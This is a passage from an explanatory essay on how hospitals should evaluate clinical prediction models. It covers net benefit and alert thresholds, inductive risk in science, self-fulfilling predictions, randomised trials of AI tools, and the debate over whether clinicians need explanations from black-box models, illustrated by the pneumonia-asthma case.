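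Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should generally choose the option with the highest expected utility, even if its advantage is not statistically significant. For example, someone hurrying home should take the bus that has averaged 30 minutes rather than the one that has averaged 35. Hoessly nevertheless advises researchers to show the uncertainty in a net benefit. A hospital has good reason to consider that uncertainty, because it can usually postpone buying a tool and collect more data, while the passenger has to board one of the buses.

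### What the calculation assumes

The figure of 265 depends on the assumption that an alert for a patient with sepsis leads to care that helps. Vickers and colleagues explain that the choice of threshold usually includes an unstated assumption about the effect of treatment. If a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect, its benefit equals its harm for a patient whose risk is 10%, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the two would be equal at a risk of 5%. A hospital that sets a 10% threshold for sepsis likewise makes an assumption about how much an early alert helps, and the calculated net benefit will be just as high if that assumption is wrong.

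Doctors catch some sepsis without the tool, but the calculation also gives a hospital without alerts a score of zero, as if they caught none. Suppose they would have suspected sepsis in time in 380 of the 420 patients for whom the tool correctly raised an alert. The alerts then add only 40 caught cases, while the false alarms subtract the equivalent of 155, so the net benefit compared with ordinary care is −115. To break even, the tool would have to catch 155 cases that the staff would have missed. A validation study can show how many such cases it catches only if the researchers also recorded what the staff already suspected.

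### Who should weigh the errors

If the right threshold depends on values, someone has to supply them, and it isn't obvious that this should be the developer. Philosophers of science have argued about a general form of this problem since the 1950s. Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), argued roughly as follows:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
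2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist must decide whether it is strong enough.
3. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their job.

We should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

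Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 by denying the first premise. He argued that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. He pointed out that one hypothesis can bear on many decisions with different stakes. People might give the same batch of vaccine to children or to animals, for instance, and no single standard for accepting that it is safe would suit both uses. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 14% has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 14%.

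Rudner's answer does little damage to Jeffrey's position, because a scientist can report a probability with an interval around it without treating either as beyond doubt. Heather Douglas raised a more serious difficulty in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), arguing that scientists risk error long before they state a conclusion, for example when they choose a method or classify their evidence. Pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides, from a study of whether dioxins cause cancer, disagreed about which ones showed tumours. How they classify the doubtful slides affects whether they are more likely to overstate or understate the chemical's danger, and any probability later calculated from the data reflects that choice.

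The sepsis model illustrates both sides. It outputs a probability and the hospital sets the alert threshold, as Jeffrey recommends. But its developer had to decide which patients in the records counted as having sepsis. The current definition for children requires suspected infection, which in practice means that a doctor ordered a microbiological test. Sokol and colleagues point out that doctors order too many of these tests, so the definition probably leads to overdiagnosis and unnecessary antibiotics. A developer who adopts it has accepted some false positives to miss fewer cases, and a hospital can't undo that choice by changing the threshold.

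Jeffrey's division of labour still works well for the threshold, since a hospital knows its own staffing and patients better than the developer does. But the developer has to disclose the earlier choices and say which errors they make more likely. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, the philosophers Emanuele Ratti and Lena Zuchowski similarly want developers to document how they traded false positives against false negatives, so that a hospital with other priorities can recognise that the tool doesn't suit it.

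### Predicting an outcome and predicting the effect of an action

Even with the right threshold, a risk score may not show whether a treatment would help. Most models estimate the chance of an outcome among similar patients who received whatever care was usual at the time. To choose a treatment, a doctor needs to know how much it would change that chance. In symbols, the model estimates *P*(*Y* | *X*), where *Y* is the outcome and *X* is what the records show about the patient. The doctor needs *P*(*Y*₁ | *X*) − *P*(*Y*₀ | *X*), where *Y*₁ is the outcome if the patient receives the treatment and *Y*₀ is the outcome if not.

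Suppose a scarce drug would reduce one patient's risk of dying from 30% to 29% and another's from 12% to 4%. A hospital that gives the drug to whoever has the highest risk will treat the first patient, although the second would benefit eight times as much. Ranking patients by risk works when the drug reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. If it reduced both risks by a fifth, the first patient's risk would fall by 6 percentage points and the second's by only 2.4. So a doctor who uses an ordinary risk score to allocate treatment needs some evidence, usually from trials, that the treatment reduces risk by the same proportion across patients.

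The pneumonia model that predicted low risk for patients with asthma, whom hospitals treated aggressively, failed for a related reason. Ratti and Zuchowski explain the failure using a distinction from the philosophy of technology. An electric screwdriver's *effect function* is to tighten screws, while its *purpose function* might be to hang a painting. The pneumonia model's effect function was to classify patients by their risk of death, and its purpose function was triage. Triage requires estimating the risk patients would face regardless of current practice, and the model had no data on that.

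The researchers who reported the case recommended simpler models that people can understand. Ratti and Zuchowski think the better lesson is to document what the data represent. If the developers had recorded that the death rates reflected intensive treatment of asthma, they could have seen that the scores were unsuitable for triage. This would probably have worked for asthma because doctors already knew about the extra care. Documentation helps less when nobody knows that one group received different treatment.

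In *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?*, Broadbent and Grote (2022) reject some epidemiologists' conclusion that machine learning should either adopt the methods of causal inference or confine itself to forecasts. They concede that predicting the result of a public health intervention very plausibly requires causal knowledge. But they argue that being convinced something is impossible is no reason to forbid people to try it, and they recommend proceeding with caution. They also quote two epidemiologists, Keil and Edwards, who consider causal inference itself "an exercise in prediction", because it predicts what would happen if we changed something.

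Broadbent and Grote are right that a ban would be premature, since nobody can say in advance which methods will work. But a hospital can't check a predicted treatment effect the way it checks a predicted outcome, because no patient both receives a treatment and goes without it. The hospital has to compare treated patients with similar untreated patients, which requires either a trial or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

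### Models that make their own predictions come true

When doctors act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes later used to check it. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can harm patients in this way and still discriminate well afterwards.

A hypothetical hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model uses tumour growth rate, and patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

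Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive that long with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The model was trained when everyone received radiotherapy, so it predicts 60% survival for the first group and 40% for the second. The hospital now treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%.

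| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours: alive at six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumours: alive at six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients have died, yet the model ranks patients better than before because the difference between the groups has grown. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model was improving.

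Van Amsterdam and colleagues' theorem covers a simple situation with one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no fact about each patient. The hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and now uses the model to treat one of the two groups. They show that if the hospital treats only patients with a good prognosis, and the treatment never makes survival less likely, the AUC cannot fall. This holds however well or badly the model discriminated in the old data, so a good external validation beforehand gives no protection.

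A model's measured performance can also fall because the model improved care. Suppose a model identifies 100 patients with a 40% risk of death and 100 with a 20% risk, and its AUC is 0.62. The hospital starts giving the high-risk group a treatment that halves their risk, preventing 20 deaths. Both groups now have a death rate of 20%, so the AUC falls to 0.50, no better than chance, and the hospital might withdraw the model for poor performance.

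Calibration reveals more than the AUC in both examples. After the change, the radiotherapy model still predicts 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% survive, so a calibration check would detect a problem. But it would also flag the second model, which helped patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, if a model was calibrated on past data and is still calibrated after doctors begin to use it, then either treatment did not change or the change made no difference to the outcome. They conclude that such a model is "not useful for decision-making".

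This conclusion is too strong for models that detect a condition the patient already has. If a model's output indicates that a wrist is probably broken, putting it in plaster doesn't change whether it was broken when the patient arrived, so the model can stay perfectly calibrated while helping many people. The theorem applies to predictions of outcomes that treatment can change, such as death or the future onset of sepsis.

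*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a prediction could become self-fulfilling with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%, and the model puts people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant below that level. None of them would receive it, and their survival might get worse. If the technology later improved enough to save some of them, the hospital would have no way of finding out.

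Acting on a prediction can prevent doctors from learning whether it was correct, even when the outcome would have been the same anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that alter the outcome from "operative" ones, which alter only how it comes about. For example, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient because a model predicts death, when the patient would have died even with life support. The prediction was correct, but the death isn't evidence of this, because the patient would have died after the withdrawal even if the model had been wrong.

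*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. This would help only partly, because doctors who treat such patients usually have a reason, for example that the patient looks stronger than the records indicate, so these patients may differ from the ones who went untreated.

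### What a trial of a tool can show

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best test of how a model affects patients. Researchers randomly choose which clinicians, or groups of clinicians, have access to the model, then compare outcomes for all their patients. The comparison includes every effect of the tool, including cases caught early and alerts ignored, and it works even if nobody understands how the model reaches its outputs. Comparing a hospital's death rates before and after it introduces a model is less reliable, because other things change at the same time.

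Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, accept that such trials are necessary but argue that they are harder to do well than drug trials, because the effect of a diagnostic tool depends on the doctor who uses it, whereas a pill has much the same contents whoever prescribes it. They cite a study of skin cancer diagnosis in which less experienced doctors benefited considerably from an AI system's advice and experienced doctors benefited only slightly. Experienced doctors who were confident but changed their minds to agree with the system tended to be misled.

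The mix of doctors in each group therefore matters. Genin and Grote discuss the seven early trials completed by 2020, several of which enrolled only four to eight clinicians. If researchers randomly divide three senior and three junior doctors into two equal groups, all the seniors will land in the same group one time in ten. Genin and Grote prefer to assign patients to doctors first, and then randomise whether each doctor-patient pair has the tool. Each doctor then works both with and without it, and serves as her own comparison.

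This scheme suits software that marks suspicious spots on an image. It suits the sepsis tool less well, because a nurse who learns from the alerts which patients to worry about will also treat her other patients differently, and the trial would understate the tool's effect. Randomising whole wards avoids this problem but requires many wards.

#### Blinding, novelty and missing patients

Doctors also behave differently when they know that researchers are comparing them with a machine. Some compete with it, and others relax and rely on it. Drug trials control for expectations by giving some patients a placebo, and in 2020 Pu Wang and colleagues tried the equivalent for software that detects polyps during a colonoscopy. In the control group, a sham system marked bubbles, faeces and wrinkles in the bowel wall. A second doctor watched the marks on a separate monitor and pointed them out with a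 laser, so the examining doctor could not tell which system was in use.

Genin and Grote think that deliberately distracting the doctors in the control group made the trial worse, because it exaggerated the benefit of the real software and exposed patients to needless risk. They suggest having a human expert in another room generate the control group's alerts, and adding a third group that receives no help. Another option is to give every doctor the software but randomly vary how much it intervenes.

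A short trial may also fail to show a tool's long-term effect. At first, doctors may be unusually alert or not yet know the tool's weaknesses. Later, they may ignore it or depend on it too much. Genin and Grote recommend running trials for longer than a few weeks and checking how the effect changes. Junior doctors who train with a tool may never acquire the skill of the doctors who first tested it, and only a very long study could detect that.

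Trial results can also favour a tool if some patients are left out of the analysis. When Google Health introduced a system for detecting diabetic eye disease at eleven clinics in Thailand, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images for poor quality, and staff asked those patients to come back another day. A trial that counted only patients whose images the system accepted would over-represent well-equipped clinics and probably richer patients. Genin and Grote therefore want researchers, where possible, to report results for everyone they assigned to the tool, as well as for those who used it as planned.

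#### Choosing what to measure

An AI system that gives a diagnosis affects patients only if it changes their treatment, so better diagnoses don't show that patients benefit. Better detection can even lead to worse care. Wang and colleagues' software found more polyps, many of them tiny. Doctors disagree about whether removing tiny polyps prevents cancer, but once a doctor has seen one, a biopsy or further treatment is likely to follow. Genin and Grote conclude that a trial should measure something that matters to patients and examine how the tool changed the decisions that staff made. Unless the trial examines those decisions, a hospital that gets a disappointing result cannot tell whether the predictions were poor or the staff ignored them.

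### Two recent trials

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which randomised almost 106,000 women, is large enough to avoid several of these problems. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read those with the highest scores. In results published in 2025, screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. False positives were about equally common in both groups, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI support.

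Detection is the kind of measure that Genin and Grote warn about, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in the *Lancet* in 2026 that there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's standard for showing that AI support was not substantially worse, but did not establish that it was better.

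AI support led to 76 more cancers found at screening (338 compared with 262) but only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). Chance could explain some of the gap, but most of the additional cancers probably would not have appeared before the next screening, if ever. The trial gives a health service a good reason to adopt the system to save radiologists' time, but it doesn't yet show that fewer women will die of breast cancer.

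The second trial tested language models and had a negative result. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical situations and asked them what the problem might be and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use at home. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in fewer than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's.

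The participants often left out important details when they described their situation, and they did not always accept the models' correct suggestions. The scenarios were fictional. The three models date from 2024, and current ones might guide users better by asking more questions. But greater medical knowledge alone could hardly have closed the gap, because the models already identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. A hospital that saw only that figure could not have known how little the models helped users.

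### Using the result somewhere else

A trial measures the average effect of one version of a tool, used by particular staff on particular patients. Ratti and Zuchowski examine how to apply such a result in a new setting. They start from Alex London and Jonathan Kimmelman's account of drug development, which holds that a drug becomes a therapy only when combined with information about the dose, the timing, the patients who should take it and the outcome to expect. London and Kimmelman call this combination an *intervention ensemble*. Researchers develop it by varying its parts and finding the limits beyond which the drug stops being useful.

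Ratti and Zuchowski propose a *learning ensemble* for machine learning, with three parts. The first describes the conditions under which the developers built the system, including its data, hardware and intended users. The second reports its measured performance, with results for important patient groups and reasons for choosing those measures. The third states the system's purpose and gives evidence that it can achieve it. A good ensemble should provide reasons to think that the system works in its original setting (ensemble-reliability) and let a new user judge whether it will work elsewhere (use-reliability). As far as they know, computational reliabilism does not draw this distinction.

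Some of the information supports a system directly, and some only rules out known failures. Ratti and Zuchowski give the example of a 2020 study that claimed to identify cancers from traces of microbes in tumour samples with 95% to 100% accuracy. Databases of microbial genes are well known to contain mislabelled human sequences. Many of the microbes had never appeared in research on human disease, and some live only in extreme environments. Researchers later found that errors in the data had produced the result. Anyone who had compared the system's output with existing biological knowledge would have had reason to doubt it despite its high accuracy.

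The analogy with drugs is useful, but the proposal leaves out part of what makes drug research informative. Drug researchers test different doses and patients to find out where a treatment stops working. Ratti and Zuchowski base their three parts largely on guidelines for *reporting* studies, which require developers to describe the conditions of a test but not to look for the conditions in which the tool fails. A hospital with fewer nurses than the trial site can learn from such a report that it differs, but not whether the difference matters. To find out, researchers would have to run the sepsis tool at several alert thresholds on wards with different numbers of nurses, and see when the alerts no longer lead to earlier treatment.

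## Whether users must know why a model gave its output

Suppose a good trial has shown that patients do better when staff receive the sepsis alerts. A nurse gets an alert for a patient whose predicted risk is 14%, and nobody in the hospital can tell her why the model gave 14% rather than 4%. Many engineers think she needs an explanation despite the trial result. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) holds that clinicians, who are responsible for the decision, need to be able to check the reasons for a prediction against their own knowledge.

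Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, defines two opposing positions:

- *Validation View:* if a black-box device has passed validation to the standards of safety and reliability used for medical drugs and devices, a clinician is justified in using its output in decisions.
- *Explanation View:* a clinician is justified in using a black-box output only if someone offers her a post-hoc explanation that enables her to understand why the device produced it.

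The Validation View states a sufficient condition and the Explanation View a necessary one. They conflict whenever a device passes validation but comes with no explanation. Both could be false, because a clinician might need something besides validation that isn't an explanation of the output, such as evidence that the test patients resembled hers. So an argument for what Holm calls the Insufficiency Claim, that validation is not enough, doesn't establish the Explanation View.

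### What can be opaque

People who call a model opaque may have quite different kinds of ignorance in mind:

| What is opaque | What the hospital does not know | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The code | What the program does, because the vendor keeps it secret or nobody on the staff can read it | Disclosure or technical training |
| What the model learned | Which patterns in a patient's record raise or lower the score | A model simple enough to read, or a method that explains outputs |
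| How the model learned it | Why training led to these patterns rather than others | Research on training |
| The link to the world | Why the patterns hold among real patients, and whether they would still hold if care changed | Medical knowledge and trials |

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, call ignorance of what a model learned "prediction opacity" and ignorance of how it learned "learning opacity". Even the designers of a neural network, who can see every step of its training, may not understand how it learned. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them repeatedly, and each adjustment depends on the ones before, so a small difference at the start can grow and lead to a different result. The result also depends on the training data. Stein and Raidl think that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because removing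 its sources would change how networks learn. A doctor can usually accept learning opacity. If she could see that a model assigns a higher risk to patients who breathe fast, she wouldn't need to know how training produced that pattern.

Not knowing what the model learned is more troubling. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch contrast deep networks with older expert systems, for which an engineer interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as rules. Anyone who knew the rules could retrace how the system reached an answer. A deep network may have millions of weights, and the patterns it extracts may combine education, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy. A doctor given an accurate description of such a pattern would know what the model had learned but not why the pattern predicted disease.

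### London's argument for relying on tests

The philosopher Alex London is the best-known opponent of requiring explanations in medicine. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Medical theories of how diseases develop and treatments work are often incomplete or wrong, so the results of good trials are often more secure than the theories offered to explain them.
2. Doctors already rely, with good reason, on treatments that nobody can explain.
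3. They can therefore rely on an opaque model for a task if tests have established that it performs that task accurately and reliably.
4. Models that people can understand are often less accurate.
5. Less accurate models lead to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests, which harm patients and cost lives.
6. Unless some other benefit makes up for this harm, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice".

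The history of medicine supports the first premise. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that this theory was false. That theory was about the body, but a nurse who asks why the model gave 14% may only want to know which readings raised the score, and she can learn that without a theory of sepsis. The weakness of medical theory is therefore a good reason not to demand an account of why the model's patterns hold in the world, but we can still show her what those patterns are.

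#### Aspirin, lithium and models

To support the second premise, London cites aspirin, which people used long before anyone understood how it worked, and lithium, which stabilises mood for reasons that are still uncertain. Chan objects that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows which facts about the patient led to the decision, and could decide against it if the patient were very unlike the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen quote this objection in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review in *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*, and reply that a doctor can also compare her patient with the people in a model's training data. They are right, and she needs a record of who those people were to make that comparison, not an explanation of the output.

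Bjerring and Busch draw a similar contrast. They argue that even when nobody knows how a drug works, a doctor can tell a patient the age and sex of the trial participants and the statistics behind the result, whereas a doctor using a black-box model may not have such basic information. This argument compares a drug's trial with a model's inner workings, but a developer can report who took part in a model's tests just as a drug company can report who took part in a trial.

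More importantly, a randomised drug trial shows what the drug does to patients, whereas a validation study shows only how accurate a model's predictions are. The evidence for lithium shows that *giving* it helps patients. The equivalent for the sepsis tool would be a trial in which patients fare better when staff receive alerts. London accepts this and wants developers to test their systems against standard care in prospective trials that measure clinically important outcomes. The comparison with lithium therefore supports only the few tools that have passed such a trial.

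Even then, the result may not hold elsewhere. Thomas Grote, whom Blackman and Veerapen also quote, argues that people often assume the effects measured in drug trials will carry over to ordinary practice, whereas a model may fail at another hospital in the same city. Blackman and Veerapen reply that openness about how a model was developed would reveal such weaknesses, and that a model can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks explanations would solve the problem. But models still differ from drugs in this respect, so a hospital needs to test a model on its own patients even though it needn't run its own trial of aspirin.

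#### Whether a less accurate model costs lives

The fifth premise assumes that greater accuracy leads to better care. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, argue that it sometimes may not. Some clinicians don't regard accuracy as the main purpose of a tool. In a study by Cai and colleagues, some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious regions of an image, which they would then examine themselves. The way people respond to an algorithm can also keep its accuracy from improving care. Experts in particular tend to reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make even minor mistakes. This tendency, called algorithm aversion, is stronger when the algorithm seems opaque.

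Suppose the hospital could replace its opaque sepsis tool, which catches 420 of 700 cases, with a readable one that catches 406 and raises just as many false alarms. The readable tool would miss 14 more cases. But if staff acted on 85% of its correct alerts and only 80% of the opaque tool's, they would act on 345 cases instead of 336, so the less accurate tool would help more patients.

Readability could also make matters worse by persuading staff to act on false alarms. Blackman and Veerapen cite a finding that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones and can be misled by the inaccurate ones. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations did not reliably help. Hatherley and colleagues have shown that the less accurate model *could* be better for patients, but a hospital needs a trial to find out whether it is.

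They also argue that even if doctors prefer readable models only out of prejudice, designers have reason to respect that preference, because doctors may refuse to use anything else. This is sensible advice about getting a tool adopted, but it doesn't show that a doctor who relies on an opaque tool is unjustified. Patients may not share the preference. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which citizens' juries were less inclined to prioritize explanations over accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

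The two sides are closer than the phrase "lethal prejudice" suggests. London rejects a blanket preference for simpler models, and Hatherley and colleagues reject one for accurate models but accept that black boxes could bring substantial benefits. A hospital could agree with both and choose whichever tool leads to better outcomes for its patients.

### A patient who asks why

Holm's main argument for explanations is based on the patient's role in the decision. In evidence-based medicine, doctors are supposed to combine the best research evidence with their own expertise and the patient's values. Under the ideal of shared decision-making, respecting those values means that doctor and patient should deliberate together using shared information. Holm argues that a patient can't do this properly without knowing the rationale for a recommendation, and that a doctor who knows only that a black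 box is usually right can't explain that rationale.

Bjerring and Busch illustrate the problem with a patient they call Mary. A deep network trained on the records of millions of people, with hundreds of facts about each, predicts an aggressive type of breast cancer better than any human expert. It gives Mary a 92% risk. When she asks why her risk is so high, her doctor can say only that the network is very accurate. In a second version of the case, the network ranks treatments by their likelihood of success and puts removing both breasts far above hormone treatment, which Mary would much prefer. The doctor can describe the side effects of each treatment but can't tell her why the network ranked surgery first. Bjerring and Busch conclude that Mary lacks something she needs to make an informed decision.

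She does, but her question could mean several things. She may be asking how much better surgery is. If 90 of 100 women like her would be alive in ten years after surgery and 87 after hormone treatment, she might well choose hormone treatment and keep her breasts. If only 40 would be alive after hormone treatment, she might not. A ranking of the treatments doesn't include these figures, but good evidence about outcomes would provide them without any explanation of the network. Or she may be asking why surgery is the better treatment for someone like her. Her doctor might be able to answer that from medical research, regardless of what the network computed.

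The answer requires access to the model only if Mary is asking which facts about *her* led to the ranking. That answer can help her find errors in her record. Suppose the network ranked surgery first because her record wrongly lists a gene that makes cancer in the other breast likely. If her doctor told her this, Mary could correct it. A validation study can't reveal the error, because it measures how often the network is right across many patients, not whether its information about Mary is correct.

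Holm defends a weaker claim than the Explanation View as he defines it. He grants that a doctor may sometimes be justified in deferring to a system solely because validation has shown it to be accurate and reliable. He asks for more than validation only where the principles of shared decision-making apply. A choice between mastectomy and hormone treatment clearly falls under those principles. They apply less clearly when a nurse orders a blood test after a sepsis alert, because the test is cheap and few patients would want to deliberate about it.

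The editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* reports that Pierce and colleagues consider accuracy enough to justify a decision about a current patient. In their view, the best reason to want a scientific explanation is that it may improve the care of future patients. This seems right about causal explanations of disease, but the error in Mary's record shows that knowing what a model relied on can also help the current patient.

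### The case that explanations are unnecessary

Blackman and Veerapen searched six databases in May 2024 and analysed 34 publications that argued for or against requiring explanations in clinical AI. They found no consensus and no trend over time. They conclude that the arguments rule out black boxes that make decisions autonomously, but do not establish a need for explanations when a clinician decides with a tool's help. They complain that many authors confuse opaque tools with automated ones, or write as if a doctor who used a tool would use nothing else.

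They answer the argument from informed consent with a dilemma. Either the doctor has other information about the patient and can use it to explain her own reasoning, or she has none and couldn't assess the model's explanation anyway. The first half is persuasive for the sepsis alert, because the nurse can examine the patient. The second half is unconvincing, because a doctor who has no idea which treatment is best could still notice that the network had used a false entry in Mary's record.

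Blackman and Veerapen also compare black boxes with things patients already accept. Doctors diagnose some conditions only by ruling out the alternatives, and by one estimate up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. About half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone. These examples show that a doctor need not know the cause of an illness to obtain valid consent. They are weaker as parallels to a black box, because a doctor who diagnoses by elimination can tell the patient which diseases were ruled out and how, and the experts who wrote a guideline can explain their reasoning to a critic. Blackman and Veerapen reject the popular comparison with MRI scanners on similar grounds, since the radiologists who interpret the scans understand the physics.

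*“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness demands explanations when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources. Blackman and Veerapen reply that patients can still understand and appeal the decision if a person makes it. This reply holds only if the person has reasons beyond the model's score. An official who gives the last intensive-care bed to whoever the model ranks first can't tell the other patients anything they could dispute.

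### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted risk factors. The researchers also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

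*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traces the model's rule that asthma lowers pneumonia patients' risk of death to the intensive care that hospitals usually gave patients with asthma. Using the rule to decide whom to send home would have deprived patients with asthma of the care that was keeping them alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk. They knew ways to fix this, such as retraining the networks without the asthma information, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. They chose logistic regression for use on patients, although it had learned the same pattern about asthma, because they could correct it by changing a single weight.

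#### A model that experts can read and edit

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate readable model to the records of 14,199 of the patients. It has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each *f*ⱼ is a curve showing how one fact about the patient changes the risk, and each *f*ᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. The curves can take any shape, and an expert can look at each one on a graph. About 11% of the patients died, or log-odds of about −2.1. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If nothing else applies, the total is −0.75, or a 32% risk of death. If asthma subtracted 0.3, the risk would fall to 26%, and a doctor who saw the list of contributions could object to the one for asthma.

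The new model had also learned the asthma pattern. It rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower-risk too, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a talk by Caruana at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds heart disease to the list. According to the abstract, the 1990s researchers did not know about the chest pain and heart disease patterns because their rule-based method had produced no rules about them.

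#### What validation would have missed

The usual validation would have missed the asthma problem. Patients with asthma also died less often in the records kept out of training, so a network that had learned the pattern would score better on the test. The error would appear only when hospitals began to treat those patients differently. A randomised trial of the new admission policy might have revealed it, but only after some patients with asthma had been sent home. Even then, any harm might not have shown in the overall death rate because the group was so small.

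However, the researchers found the problem by reading a different model trained on the same kind of records, not by inspecting the neural networks. A developer today could likewise use a readable model to search the data for dangerous patterns and then deploy an opaque one. But the readable model may miss something the opaque one has learned, as the rule-based method apparently did with chest pain.

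A developer can also probe a black box by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record and seeing whether the predicted risk falls. The model uses only 46 facts about each patient, so it would be feasible to try changing every one, though not every combination. Reading a model also has limits. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They did not try to examine every term in their article. For each of three patients, they showed the six terms that added most to the risk.

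#### London's reply

London denies that the pneumonia case supports a general demand for readable models. Like Ratti and Zuchowski, he thinks the problem was that the model predicted death under standard care, while its purpose was to help decide who needs care. He would restrict each model to the decisions for which tests have established its accuracy. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) agrees about the facts, describing the original model as correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers, but in need of repair before anyone bases treatment on it.

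They disagree about the repair. London points out that every patient's outcome reflects the care they received, and this is a serious problem for Caruana's approach. Experts noticed the asthma term because it was surprising. A term that makes cancer look dangerous would not surprise them, but good treatment may also have made cancer look less dangerous than it is. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* counts it in a model's favour when clinical experts would expect the features that drive a prediction. The pneumonia case shows that a surprising feature is a useful warning, but an expected one can still be wrong for the decision. If hardly any of the asthma patients went without intensive care, experts also cannot work out from the records what the corrected asthma term should be.

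Even so, London's remedy depends on someone noticing that the test and the intended use differ. In the 1990s, researchers knew the intended use but noticed the difference only when they read the rule. The case is therefore good evidence that developers and hospitals should examine what a model has learned before they use it. It gives less support to the Explanation View, which concerns the clinician and the individual output. A doctor who saw that asthma had lowered her patient's score could have disregarded the score, but she should not have had to catch an error that was in the model from the start.

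### Whether readable models are less accurate

London's fourth premise, that understandable models are often less accurate, was once close to received opinion. In 2016 the American defence research agency DARPA wrote of an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. Blackman and Veerapen offer a general argument for it. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can at most equal the best model overall:

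max accuracy (explainable models) ≤ max accuracy (all models)

This is true, but no developer finds the best possible model. Developers choose a model using data from a limited number of patients, and a very flexible method may fit chance patterns in that data. Choosing from a narrower set of models can therefore produce a better one in practice. Blackman and Veerapen acknowledge that a particular explainable model may outperform a particular opaque one, so a hospital can't use their inequality to determine which of two products is more accurate.

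Caruana and colleagues compared several methods on both of their prediction tasks. The figures are AUCs:

| Method | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
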